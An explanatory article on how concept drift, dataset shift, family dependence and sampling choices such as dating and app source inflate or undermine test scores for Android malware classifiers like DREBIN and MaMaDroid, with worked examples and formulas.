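# Concept drift and dataset shift in the evaluation of malware classifiers

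## Malware classifiers and what their test scores assume

A malware classifier is a program that sorts files into malware (malicious software) and goodware (benign software). A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from a collection of files that people have already labeled, perhaps with some errors, and the classifier then applies those rules to new files. To estimate how often it will misclassify new files, developers usually hold back a random part of the collection from training and count the errors on that part. The estimate is good only if future files resemble the collection, and they resemble it less over time because attackers rewrite their malware and ordinary developers update their apps. Malware researchers call this change concept drift. Dataset shift is the broader term for any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

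Much of the evidence comes from Android. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) chose Android for *TESSERACT*, their study of biased testing, because it had a large public collection of timestamped apps and they could reproduce other groups' classifiers. Two of those classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, illustrate how malware classifiers work.

### From a program to a list of features

Learning algorithms work on numbers, so someone has to decide which facts about a program to record as numbers. These facts are its features.

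*DREBIN* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) used static analysis, which examines an app without running it. The system collects text strings from each app's manifest and compiled code. The manifest is a file in which every Android app declares the hardware and permissions it needs, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The compiled code yields the app's calls to sensitive Android functions (API calls), the permissions those calls actually use, and any network addresses. The strings fall into eight sets, with roughly 545,000 different strings across all the apps. DREBIN represents each app as a list with one entry per string, which is one if the app contains that string and zero if it doesn't.

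The classifier on top is a linear support vector machine. Training gives every string $s$ a weight $w_s$, chosen so that the known malware and the known goodware end up on opposite sides of a boundary with as wide a gap as possible. To judge a new app $x$, the system adds up the weights of the strings it contains,

$$f(x) = \sum_{s \in x} w_s ,$$

and flags the app if the sum exceeds a threshold $t$.

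The weights are easy to interpret. FakeInstaller is a malware family (a group of malicious programs that share code or behaviour) that hides in repackaged copies of popular apps and sends text messages to premium-rate numbers. Its most heavily weighted features were a call that sends a text message (1.12), the permission to send one (0.84) and the telephone hardware (0.57). For another family, GoldDream, the feature with the second-largest weight was the name of one server (0.93), which helps only as long as the attackers keep using that server.

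Mariconti, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2016), in *MaMaDroid*, which they presented at a security conference in 2017, wanted features that would age more slowly. Individual API calls come and go with each Android release, and their collection contained more than ten million distinct ones. So MaMaDroid first extracts the graph of which function can call which, then replaces each call with the name of the package it belongs to (`java.io`, say) or with a coarser family such as `java` or `android`, which has nothing to do with malware families. It then counts how often one package follows another. If $O_{jk}$ is the number of times package $k$ comes directly after package $j$, the feature is the proportion

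$$P_{jk} = \frac{O_{jk}}{\sum_i O_{ji}} .$$

If 40 calls follow a call to `java.io` and 30 of them go to one other package, the transition from `java.io` to that package has a probability of 0.75. A table of such probabilities is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The experiments used 341 packages, which gave 341 × 341 = 116,281 features per app. The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and then vote. The package version used 101 trees.

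DREBIN has lasted. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, still included it among five representative Android classifiers.

### Labels, and how to count mistakes

Both systems need examples with known labels, and two institutions supply most of them in Android research. One is VirusTotal, which runs any file a user submits through more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. The Spanish company Hispasec launched it in 2004 and Google bought it in 2012, according to Virus Bulletin (2018).

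AndroZoo is a growing research collection of Android apps from Google Play and other markets. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues date it to 2016 in *AndroZoo*, and it held 27.4 million apps by mid-2026. For each app with a VirusTotal scan, AndroZoo's *Lists of APKs* give the number of engines that flagged it.

Labels of this kind are based on antivirus scan results. Arp and colleagues, for instance, labeled an app malicious if at least two of ten chosen scanners flagged it. The scores below measure agreement with these labels.

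Suppose a test set holds 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and a classifier produces these invented counts:

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as goodware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually malware | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Actually goodware | 30 false positives (FP) | 870 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is TP / (TP + FP) = 90/120 = 0.75.
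- Recall, the share of malware that the classifier catches, is TP / (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 0.90. Other names for it are detection rate and true positive rate.
- The false positive rate, the share of goodware that sets off an alarm, is FP / (FP + TN) = 30/900, or about 0.033.
- F1, or the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 0.82.

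Plain accuracy would be 960 correct out of 1,000, or 0.96. That score is misleadingly high, because a program that labeled every file benign would reach 0.90 on the same data without catching any malware. Researchers therefore prefer F1, which gives no credit for true negatives.

One classifier can produce many such tables, depending on its threshold $t$. Raising $t$ in DREBIN reduces false alarms but misses more malware, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate. Arp and colleagues reported that DREBIN detected 94% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. They considered that rate acceptable for a phone, since the average American smartphone carried 41 apps in 2012. An app store checking a million benign apps would get 10,000 false alarms at the same rate.

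### Random hold-out and cross-validation

A classifier that had memorised its training files would score perfectly on them and be useless on any others, so it has to be tested on files it was not trained on. In a random hold-out, the tester shuffles the collection, trains the classifier on one part and counts its errors on the rest. Arp and colleagues trained on 66% of their apps and tested on the remainder, repeated this with ten random splits, and averaged the results.

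In k-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles the collection and splits it into $k$ equal parts, or folds. Each fold is used once as the test set while the other $k-1$ are used for training, so every file is used for both. The reported score is the average over the $k$ rounds. Mariconti and colleagues used ten folds, and Pendlebury and colleagues list ten malware papers that rely on some version of the method.

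Why should an average like this say anything about files nobody has seen? The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Write each file as a pair $(X, Y)$, its features and its true label, and let $P$ be the probability distribution that such pairs come from. Let $f$ be the classifier that results from the training set $T$. Let the loss $\ell$ equal 1 when $f$ gets a label wrong and 0 when it gets it right. The developer wants to know the future error rate, which is the expected loss on a new pair from $P$:

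$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X), Y)\right].$$

The test delivers the average loss over $m$ held-out files:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(f(X_i), Y_i).$$

Now hold the training set fixed, which fixes $f$ as well, and ask what $\hat{R}$ will be on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R} \mid T] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_i), Y_i) \mid T\right] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} R(f) = R(f).$$

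The first step uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The second step, which replaces each test file's expected loss with the future error rate, needs the i.i.d. assumption that all samples, in training and in use, come independently from one unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, the hold-out error equals the future error rate on average.

The same result applies to $k$-fold cross-validation, except that each round trains on only $n - n/k$ of the $n$ files, so the average estimates the error of a classifier trained on that many files. Arlot and Celisse (2009), in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, point out that this usually makes the estimate slightly pessimistic, because more data tends to help. Under the i.i.d. assumption, ten-fold cross-validation therefore, if anything, slightly overstates the classifier's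 error.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error over many possible training sets better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. They also found the usual confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The algebra above applies to averages over files, such as the error rate, and to averages within one class, such as recall and the false positive rate. For F1, which is a ratio of counts, it holds only approximately, and only in large test sets.

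Sampling error is mostly a side issue for malware classifiers. With 10,000 independent test files and a true error rate of 4%, chance alone moves a hold-out estimate by about 0.2 percentage points. If the test files come from a distribution $P$ but the classifier is used on files from a different distribution $Q$, the test still estimates the error under $P$. A larger sample from $P$ makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct for the difference between $P$ and $Q$.

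### Two assumptions in one

"Independent" and "identically distributed" are separate conditions, and either can fail without the other. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual of the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that together they mean all samples come from the same generative process and that this process has no memory of the samples it has already produced. It warns that this assumption rarely holds in practice.

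Test scores assume that samples are independent, so that the training set doesn't reveal the answers to the test set. Malware fits this assumption poorly because it comes in families, whose members are often the same app with slight changes. Arp and colleagues measured the effect on DREBIN by training it twice for each of the 20 largest families, once with no samples of the family and once with ten. The ten samples raised average detection by more than 25 percent, and detection became perfect for three families. A random split of a large collection will almost always put some of each family in the training set. This would be a fair test if future malware consisted only of more variants of the same families in the same proportions. When a new family appears, however, the classifier has trained on no samples of it, a case the random split hardly tests.

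Using a test score to predict performance on future apps assumes that those apps follow the same distribution as the training and test apps. The DREBIN apps date from August 2010 to October 2012. Shuffling them before the split gives the training and test sets about the same mix of months, however much Android malware changed over that period. A good score on a shuffled test is therefore no evidence that the assumption holds for future apps. The classifier may even have trained on apps from late 2012 before being tested on apps from 2010, an order no user will experience.

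This matters because the published scores were very high but did not carry over to use. In its best test, MaMaDroid reached a precision of 0.98, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.99, and the package version's F1 stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 on the five other pairings of malware and goodware. Because scores like these left almost nothing to improve, Pendlebury and colleagues opened their paper by asking whether Android malware classification was a solved problem. Yet Mariconti and colleagues had themselves reported an average F1 of 0.73 for MaMaDroid on apps two years newer than the training data. In *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of Pendlebury and colleagues' study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues still described the problem as far from solved. In *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android apps from 2013 to 2025, every model did best on the i.i.d. split and fell sharply on later years.

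Pendlebury and colleagues rebuilt DREBIN from its published description, ran MaMaDroid's original code, and replicated the baseline results of both, so the original scores were not the product of sloppy work. They were sound measurements of how each classifier does on more files from the same shuffled collection, but the classifiers failed on later files.

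## Why the assumption fails and how performance decays

DREBIN and MaMaDroid did worse on later apps because the apps had changed since the classifiers were trained. Malware authors have a strong motive to change their programs, since they lose income when scanners recognise them. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020), a study of how to spot ageing classifiers, describes how this motive leads malware authors to disguise the features of their malware and develop new exploits. Malware authors can also change their methods abruptly when defences improve.

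Let $P_t(x,y)$ be the probability that a file appearing at time $t$ has features $x$ and true label $y$, and let time 0 be the training period. The i.i.d. assumption requires $P_t$ to be the same at every $t$. Dataset shift means that $P_t$ differs from $P_0$.

### Three ways the data can change

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to split it:

$$P_t(x,y) = P_t(y \mid x)\,P_t(x) = P_t(x \mid y)\,P_t(y).$$

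Here $P_t(x)$ is how common each combination of features is, and $P_t(y \mid x)$ is the chance that a file with those features belongs to each class, malware or goodware. $P_t(y)$ is the share of files in each class, and $P_t(x \mid y)$ is how common each combination of features is within a class. Each type of shift changes one factor while the factor it is multiplied by stays the same. The examples below come from Barbero and colleagues.

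| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Malware example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_t(x)$ | $P_t(y \mid x)$ | Some API calls become more frequent |
| Prior shift | $P_t(y)$ | $P_t(x \mid y)$ | Malware becomes more common |
| Concept shift | $P_t(y \mid x)$ | $P_t(x)$, in the strict definition | A new family has the same features as goodware |

Concept shift can occur without anyone redefining malware, as in the concept-shift example, because a classifier works only with $x$. Suppose a set of strings has so far occurred only in harmless flashlight apps, so that $P_0(\text{malware} \mid x) = 0$. Then a new malware family appears whose apps contain exactly those strings and hide their malicious code from static analysis. If half of the apps with those strings are now malware, a classifier that relies only on the strings can get no more than half of them right. If the classifier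 also had a feature that separates the two groups, the same event would be a covariate shift, because the new family would have its own feature combinations and the flashlight apps would keep their old label. The type of shift therefore depends on the features as well as on the malware. Concept shift can also come from the labels, for instance if antivirus vendors start labeling as malware an aggressive advertising program that they used to tolerate.

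Prior shift can also change $P_t(y \mid x)$, which makes the definitions overlap. Suppose 20% of malware and 1% of goodware have some combination of features. If malware is 10% of all files, a file with that combination is malware with probability 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.009), or about 0.69. If malware is 1% of all files, the probability is about 0.17, so the more likely label changes from malware to goodware even though the distribution of features within each class is the same.

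*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts problems by causal direction to avoid the overlap between covariate shift and prior shift. It allows covariate shift only where the features cause the label, as in fraud detection, where a cardholder's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud. It allows prior shift only where the label causes the features, as in diagnosis, where a disease produces symptoms. Malware detection fits either description. What a program does makes it malicious, but its author's intention to steal also determines what goes into it.

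The choice affects the name for the most important case, a new family with features nobody has seen before. If the features cause the label, this is a covariate shift, since no existing file has changed its label. If the label causes the features, Moreno-Torres and colleagues count any change in $P_t(x \mid y)$ as concept shift, and a new family certainly changes what malware looks like. For someone testing a classifier the first reading is more useful, because it separates files that merely look new from files whose correct label has changed. (The paper's conclusion adds to the confusion by describing prior shift as if $P_t(y \mid x)$ stayed fixed, which contradicts its own formal definition.)

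Real data rarely change in only one of these ways. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it uncommon for both factors to change at once, but they also observed that an adversary can introduce any kind of shift, and malware classifiers face adversaries. Barbero and colleagues consider it extremely difficult in practice to determine how much of a classifier's error comes from each type of shift.

### Where the terms come from

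The phrase "concept drift" goes back at least to 1986, when it appeared in the subtitle of Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond Incremental Processing*. Their companion paper, *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986), described STAGGER, a program that learns from examples one at a time. One of their illustrations was a fox that must revise its idea of prey when summer turns a rabbit's coat brown. They also pointed out that a single wrong prediction may be noise or the first sign of drift, a problem that anyone monitoring a classifier still has.

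The fox example blurs the distinction that later authors tried to draw between covariate shift and concept shift. In today's terms it is a covariate shift, because a brown rabbit was prey all along. In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, Widmer and Kubat (1996) described something closer to concept shift. They traced drift to circumstances that the learner can't observe. For example, the same temperature might count as mild in Siberia and cold in Central Africa. They also cited a result from learning theory that no algorithm can keep up with unrestricted drift. If the correct answer for every input switches at random after each example, past examples are useless. Any guarantee that a classifier can cope with drift therefore depends on some limit on how far or how often the data change.

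The term "dataset shift" has a different origin. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) edited a book with the term in its title. Dataset shift need not involve time, since biased data collection has the same effect. Moreno-Torres and colleagues adopted the term because they had found the same idea under different names, such as "changing environments" and "fracture points". One earlier paper defined covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the reverse of the usual meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also proposed "concept shift" for what most authors were calling concept drift.

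Definitions still varied after that proposal. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) formally defines concept drift as any difference in the joint distribution of inputs and target between two points in time. This includes both real drift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, and virtual drift, a change in $P(x)$, a term for which the survey lists several conflicting earlier meanings. Yet its abstract describes concept drift as primarily a change in the relation between the inputs and the target.

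Malware researchers use both definitions of concept drift. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) cites the survey for the narrow one. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) counts any change over time in the statistical properties of the data as concept drift. Barbero and colleagues distinguish the three shifts but call all of them concept drift, as is customary in security research. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a method for updating malware detectors, does the same.

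Some of the disagreement is about substance. *ADAPT* treats malware evolution as real drift, in which the relation between features and labels changes. The benchmark *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) defines temporal shift as a change in malware that leaves $P(y \mid x)$ fixed. Either view can be correct depending on the features, as the flashlight example showed, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) allows for both.

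"Label drift" and "label shift" are also easy to confuse. *FARM* (2026), which sorts malware into families, uses "label drift" to mean the arrival of families that were absent from training. In *ADAPT*, "label shift" is another name for prior shift.

### From shift to time decay

Whatever the name, a shift matters to the user only if it changes how often the classifier is wrong. Time decay is the fall in a fixed classifier's performance as the test data get further from the training period, and its link to shift follows from the definition of the error rate. Keep the classifier $f$ fixed, and let the loss $\ell$ again equal 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The error rate at time $t$ is

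$$R_t(f) = \sum_{x,y} \ell(f(x),y)\,P_t(x,y).$$

Subtracting the error rate on new files from the training period gives

$$R_t(f) - R_0(f) = \sum_{x,y} \ell(f(x),y)\,\left[P_t(x,y) - P_0(x,y)\right].$$

The loss picks out the pairs of features and label that the classifier gets wrong. Call this set $W$. Because $f$ doesn't change, $W$ doesn't either, and the equation becomes

$$R_t(f) - R_0(f) = P_t(W) - P_0(W).$$

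The classifier labels any feature list the same way it did on the day of release. Its error rises because it now receives more files that it would have misclassified at release too.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_0) = \max_A \left|P_t(A)-P_0(A)\right| = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y}\left|P_t(x,y)-P_0(x,y)\right|.$$

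It is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Since $W$ is one of the sets $A$, the error can't change by more than this distance:

$$\left|R_t(f)-R_0(f)\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_t,P_0).$$

If nothing has shifted, the distance is zero and the true error rate can't change, so decay requires shift. But shift doesn't always cause decay, because probability can move without entering $W$.

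In a hypothetical example, 10% of files are malware and a classifier catches all of it. Half of the malware then changes, so that its feature lists are entirely new. This moves 5% of the total probability, so the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05. If the classifier still flags all the changed files, its error rate stays the same. If it misses them all, its error rate rises by 0.05, which is the largest increase possible at that distance.

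In the bad case, recall drops from 1.00 to 0.50, even though the error rate rises by only five points. Recall is an average over malware alone, so it can fall by no more than the distance between the old and new malware distributions, which is 0.5 here.

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, discuss a closely related inequality from the theory of drift. It bounds the error after drift by the earlier error plus the largest change in error that any classifier of the same type could suffer. They call such bounds very loose on average, because they cover a worst case that is possible but unlikely. That seems fair for sensors or shopping habits, but it is less reassuring for malware, where an author who tests new versions against existing scanners is searching for exactly the changes that move files into $W$.

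The bound is also hard to estimate. DREBIN has about 545,000 possible strings, so most feature lists in a sample may occur only once. A distance computed directly from two such samples would be near 1 even if both came from the same month. Measuring how much a classifier has decayed requires running it on later files with known labels.

### Shifts that do no harm

DREBIN can still detect malware that has changed. A string that never occurred in the training data has no weight, so an app that adds such strings and keeps its old ones gets the same score as before. FakeInstaller can move to a new server without losing its most heavily weighted features, because it still has to send texts. GoldDream is more likely to evade detection after such a move, because DREBIN recognises it partly by a server name.

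Prior shift does not change recall or the false positive rate, because the distribution of files within each class stays the same. The overall error rate can still change, since it is the average of the two classes' error rates, weighted by their shares of the files. With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 1/30, increasing malware from 10% to 20% of all files raises the overall error rate from 4.0% to 4.7%. The same increase changes precision more, from 75% to 87%.

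Covariate shift can harm a classifier because it has learned the correct labels only approximately, and mostly in regions where it had training data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini et al., 2026) describes two kinds of drift that can cause errors even though every old label stays valid. In "zoom-in" drift, new data concentrate in a region that was thinly covered during training. An example would be a malware family that had only a handful of training samples and suddenly becomes the most common. In "expansionary" drift, data appear in a region that was previously empty, as with a wholly new family.

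A shift can even improve the score, so a steady or rising score is not evidence that the data have stayed the same. If a family that the classifier recognises easily becomes more common, recall goes up. If vendors start labelling an advertising program as malware, the false positives of a classifier that already flagged it become true positives.

A falling score doesn't always mean that a better classifier is available. Hinder and colleagues point out that a fixed model's error can change while the best possible model stays the same, and that the best possible model can change while the fixed model's error doesn't. For example, if more apps turn up with features that are equally common in malware and goodware, errors will increase, and retraining on the same features won't help.

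### When new families replace old ones

For a malware classifier, the most straightforward route from shift to decay is a gradual turnover of families. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier has a recall of 95% on families it trained on and 40% on families it didn't. On the day of release all malware belongs to known families. From then on, the share of test malware from new families grows by 5 percentage points a month. After $t$ months the share is $q_t = 0.05t$, and

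$$\text{recall}_t = 0.95\,(1-q_t) + 0.40\,q_t = 0.95 - 0.0275\,t.$$

| Months after training | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of malware from new families | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Recall of the fixed classifier | 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.84 | 0.785 | 0.73 | 0.675 | 0.62 |
| Recall on a random split of all files so far | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |

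Recall loses a third of its value within a year, even though the classifier performs as well on each group of families as it did at the start. If the new families share no feature lists with the old ones, the malware distributions at month 12 are 0.6 apart. Under the bound, recall could have fallen by up to 60 points. It falls by only 33 because the classifier still catches some of the new malware.

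The bottom row assumes that someone pools and shuffles all the files collected so far, then trains a new copy of the classifier on one part and tests it on the other. The training part now includes samples of the new families, so recall returns to about 0.95 if these are as easy to learn as the old ones. Pendlebury and colleagues make the same point about cross-validation. With ten folds, the two samples of a two-sample family have a 10% chance of landing in the same fold, which would leave the family out of training when that fold is tested. For a family of three the chance is about 1%, and only families with a single sample are always new to the classifier.

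Recall falls each month by the growth in the share of new families times the gap in recall between old and new families, which is 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275, or 2.75 points. A second classifier with the same 95% recall on known families but 80% on new ones would lose 0.75 points a month and have a recall of 0.86 after a year. The two classifiers would score about equally on a random split, although the first misses nearly three times as much malware as the second by month 12.

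New goodware can also raise the false positive rate. If a classifier flags 1% of familiar kinds of goodware and 5% of new kinds, and new kinds grow from none to 60% of all goodware, the rate rises from 1% to 3.4%.

The example is optimistic in holding recall on known families at 95%, because those families change too. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* names changes within families, such as new functions and new disguises, as the main source of drift in malware. The straight line is also an assumption. Gama and colleagues distinguish sudden, incremental and gradual change, as well as old patterns that return, so a real curve may drop in a single month or partly recover.

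New families are a bigger problem for classifiers that predict which family a sample belongs to. These classifiers can only choose among the families in their training data, so without an option to abstain, they will misclassify every sample of a new family.

### When files are not independent

A random split can overstate performance even without drift. Imagine that each year brings 100 new families from one unchanging pool of possible families, and that each family produces 100 files. On a random split of one year's files, the classifier above would score about 95%. The next year's files would come from families it had not seen, and it would catch 40% of them. The gap arises because the random split puts files from the same family in both the training and test sets, so the test files are not independent of the training files. A split that kept each family entirely in one set would have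 revealed the gap.

Dependence also makes a test set smaller than it looks. If the classifier misses one member of a family, it will probably miss others, so the second file adds less information than the first. Let the test set consist of $n$ files in clusters of $m$, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the loss on a single file, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the losses on two files from the same cluster. The losses in one cluster add up to a quantity with variance

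$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

There are $n/m$ independent clusters. Adding up their variances and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average loss:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

For independent files it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The test set is therefore worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

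independent files. With 10,000 files in clusters of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198.

If the true error rate is 4%, these clusters raise the standard error from about 0.2 percentage points to about 1.4, so two classifiers whose scores differ by one point may well be equally good. The data can easily be too imprecise to justify publishing scores to two decimal places.

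Adding more files from the same families barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 families and a within-family correlation of 0.5, it cannot exceed 100 / 0.5 = 200, even with a million files. Spreading the 10,000 files over 1,000 families of ten would raise it to about 1,800. Real families differ greatly in size, which makes the effective sample smaller than the formula predicts, because a few large families can dominate the average. Removing near-duplicates reduces the number of files but loses little information.

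## Choosing, dating and labelling the samples

Keeping the test files newer than the training files prevents one kind of unfair test, but researchers still have to decide which files to collect, how to date them and which to label as malware. Chow and colleagues showed how much these decisions can matter by comparing two Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, which Barbero and colleagues had built for their work on ageing classifiers. The datasets are similar in size for 2014 to 2018, with 241,611 apps in APIGraph and 259,230 in Transcendent. Both also follow the field's accepted rules: the training apps are older than the test apps, goodware and malware come from the same months, and about one test app in ten is malware. Yet all five classifiers had higher F1 scores on APIGraph.

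The gap is large for classifiers trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015. DREBIN averaged about 0.85 on APIGraph and 0.71 on Transcendent. MalScan, which uses the graph of function calls as MaMaDroid does, averaged 0.67 and 0.45. (These averages are values of Area Under Time, or AUT, which summarises a curve of scores over successive test periods.) APIGraph isn't easier for every pair of years, though. RAMDA, a neural network, scored 0.59 on APIGraph and 0.74 on Transcendent when trained on apps from 2017 and tested on apps from 2018.

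Part of the explanation is that the two datasets contain different malware. Chow and colleagues computed the family overlap, which is the share of test malware that belongs to a family already present in the 2014 training data. In Transcendent new families steadily replaced the old ones, while APIGraph showed no clear trend. The measure is approximate because family names come from antivirus engines, and *An Analysis of Android Malware* warns that tools for merging those names can silently add noise when the engines disagree. But a difference in family turnover would produce a difference in decay, and the question is why two groups sampling the same years ended up with different malware. Their choices differed in several ways:

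| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Date used | First submission to VirusTotal | Modification date of the app's code |
| Engines needed to count as malware | 15 | 4 |
| Share of goodware found on Google Play | 99.99% | 95% |
| Share of malware found on Google Play | 10% | 49% |
| Largest other source of malware | VirusShare, a malware repository (82%) | Anzhi, an app market (38%) |

One app can appear in several places, so the shares for a class can add up to more than 100%.

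### Which date to use

An Android app has at least three kinds of date. Its creation date, which researchers call the dex date, is the time stored with its compiled code. Its publication date is the day a market such as Google Play released it. A third-party date is the day a collection first received it, such as the day someone first submitted it to VirusTotal or the day AndroZoo downloaded it.

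Suppose someone compiles a malicious app in 2014, a market publishes it in 2017, and VirusTotal first receives it in 2018. The 2014 creation date is right for studying how malware authors' techniques develop, but a test of a scanner that protects the market should use the 2017 publication date. Chow and colleagues' industrial partners confirmed that old malware still circulates years after it first appeared. Attackers can also easily change dex dates, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove them by default.

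Sampling by creation date also makes a dataset depend on when someone assembles it. Chow and colleagues resampled the Transcendent dataset three times from the May 2025 version of AndroZoo, and three times from a reconstruction of the version available when Barbero and colleagues collected their apps. They otherwise followed the original sampling procedure, including the number of malicious apps per month. The samples from the 2025 version had a higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018, and they varied less. AndroZoo had evidently kept adding apps with old creation dates, many of them from known families. Chow and colleagues attribute this to old malware reappearing. AndroZoo's crawling could also have contributed, since a wider search finds more old apps, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

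Could a third-party date stand in for the publication date? To find out, Chow and colleagues took about 430,000 apps that Google Play had published between 2021 and 2023 and compared their upload dates with their VirusTotal and AndroZoo dates, month by month. Let $A$ be the set of apps that Google Play published in a given month, and $B$ the set that another service first recorded in that month. The cosine similarity of the two is

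$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are equally large, this is simply the share of apps that both services date to the same month. The averages were:

| Compared with Google Play upload dates | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, goodware | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| VirusTotal, malware | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| AndroZoo, goodware | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| AndroZoo, malware | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

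A low similarity might be harmless if every app reached VirusTotal two months late, because the apps would stay in the same order. The authors therefore also used dynamic time warping, which shifts and stretches one timeline to fit another and measures the remaining distance. For comparison, they gave each app a random date after its upload. In 2021, the VirusTotal dates for malware were 85% as far from the upload dates as the random dates were, rising to 98% in 2022 and 100% in 2023. AndroZoo's dates were closer, at 65%, 76% and 90%, but they are also a poor record of which apps were on Google Play in a given month.

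Chow and colleagues conclude that anyone modelling a market must use its publication dates. This limits the test to apps that a market released and dated, and an app on several markets has several dates. Windows programs have no central market. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 3.2 million files, most of them Windows programs, dated by first submission to VirusTotal. Chow and colleagues accept third-party dates as a possible substitute where nothing better exists. Their measurements cover only Google Play, so the size of the error from using such dates for Windows files is unknown.

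### Where the apps come from

Google Play dominates in Western countries, while other markets are more common in Eastern ones. To test whether a classifier trained on one source works on another, Chow and colleagues collected 15,000 goodware and 15,000 malware apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other markets combined. Each training set had 10,000 apps of each class, and each test set had 4,500 goodware and 500 malware apps. They drew three random samples for each combination and ignored dates, so the F1 scores below reflect differences between markets, not changes over time. HCC is a neural network that also learns from malware-family labels.

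| Training apps | Test apps | DREBIN | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same arrangement | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Goodware from other markets, malware from Google Play | 0.082 | 0.076 |

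DREBIN's F1 score falls from 0.776 to 0.265 when it is trained on Google Play apps and tested on apps from other markets instead of Google Play. This is only slightly better than flagging every app in these test sets, which would give a precision of 0.10, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.18.

The highest DREBIN score in the table, 0.899, is an artefact of where the samples come from. All the goodware comes from Google Play and all the malware from elsewhere, so anything that reveals an app's market also reveals its label. For example, if developers included a particular library in every app for one of the other markets, harmful or not, its strings would appear only in malware during training, and DREBIN would give them large positive weights. Those weights would improve the test score, because the test set has the same mix of sources, but they would be useless to the operator of either market,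 whose harmless and malicious apps come from the same place.

The last row confirms this. The authors kept the training set but swapped the sources in the test set, taking goodware from other markets and malware from Google Play. DREBIN's score fell to 0.082, less than half the score from flagging every app. The earlier score of 0.899 had depended mostly on information about where an app came from.

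APIGraph is close to this arrangement, since nearly all its goodware is on Google Play but only a tenth of its malware is. Transcendent has a milder form of the same mismatch. Chow and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on APIGraph had steadier false positive rates than those trained on Transcendent, as one would expect if goodware were easy to recognise by its origin.

Mixing markets in both classes avoids the artefact but can hide poor performance on the smaller markets. When DREBIN trained on a mixture with 80% of its apps from Google Play, it scored 0.774 on Google Play, 0.573 on other markets and 0.712 on a mixed test set. The mixed score mostly reflects the larger market. The authors recommend drawing goodware and malware from the same markets in the same proportions, and reporting a separate score for each market. Reporting separate scores can be hard. In their own experiment,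 they had to combine the smaller markets because each had too few apps to compare with Google Play.

### What a detection threshold leaves out

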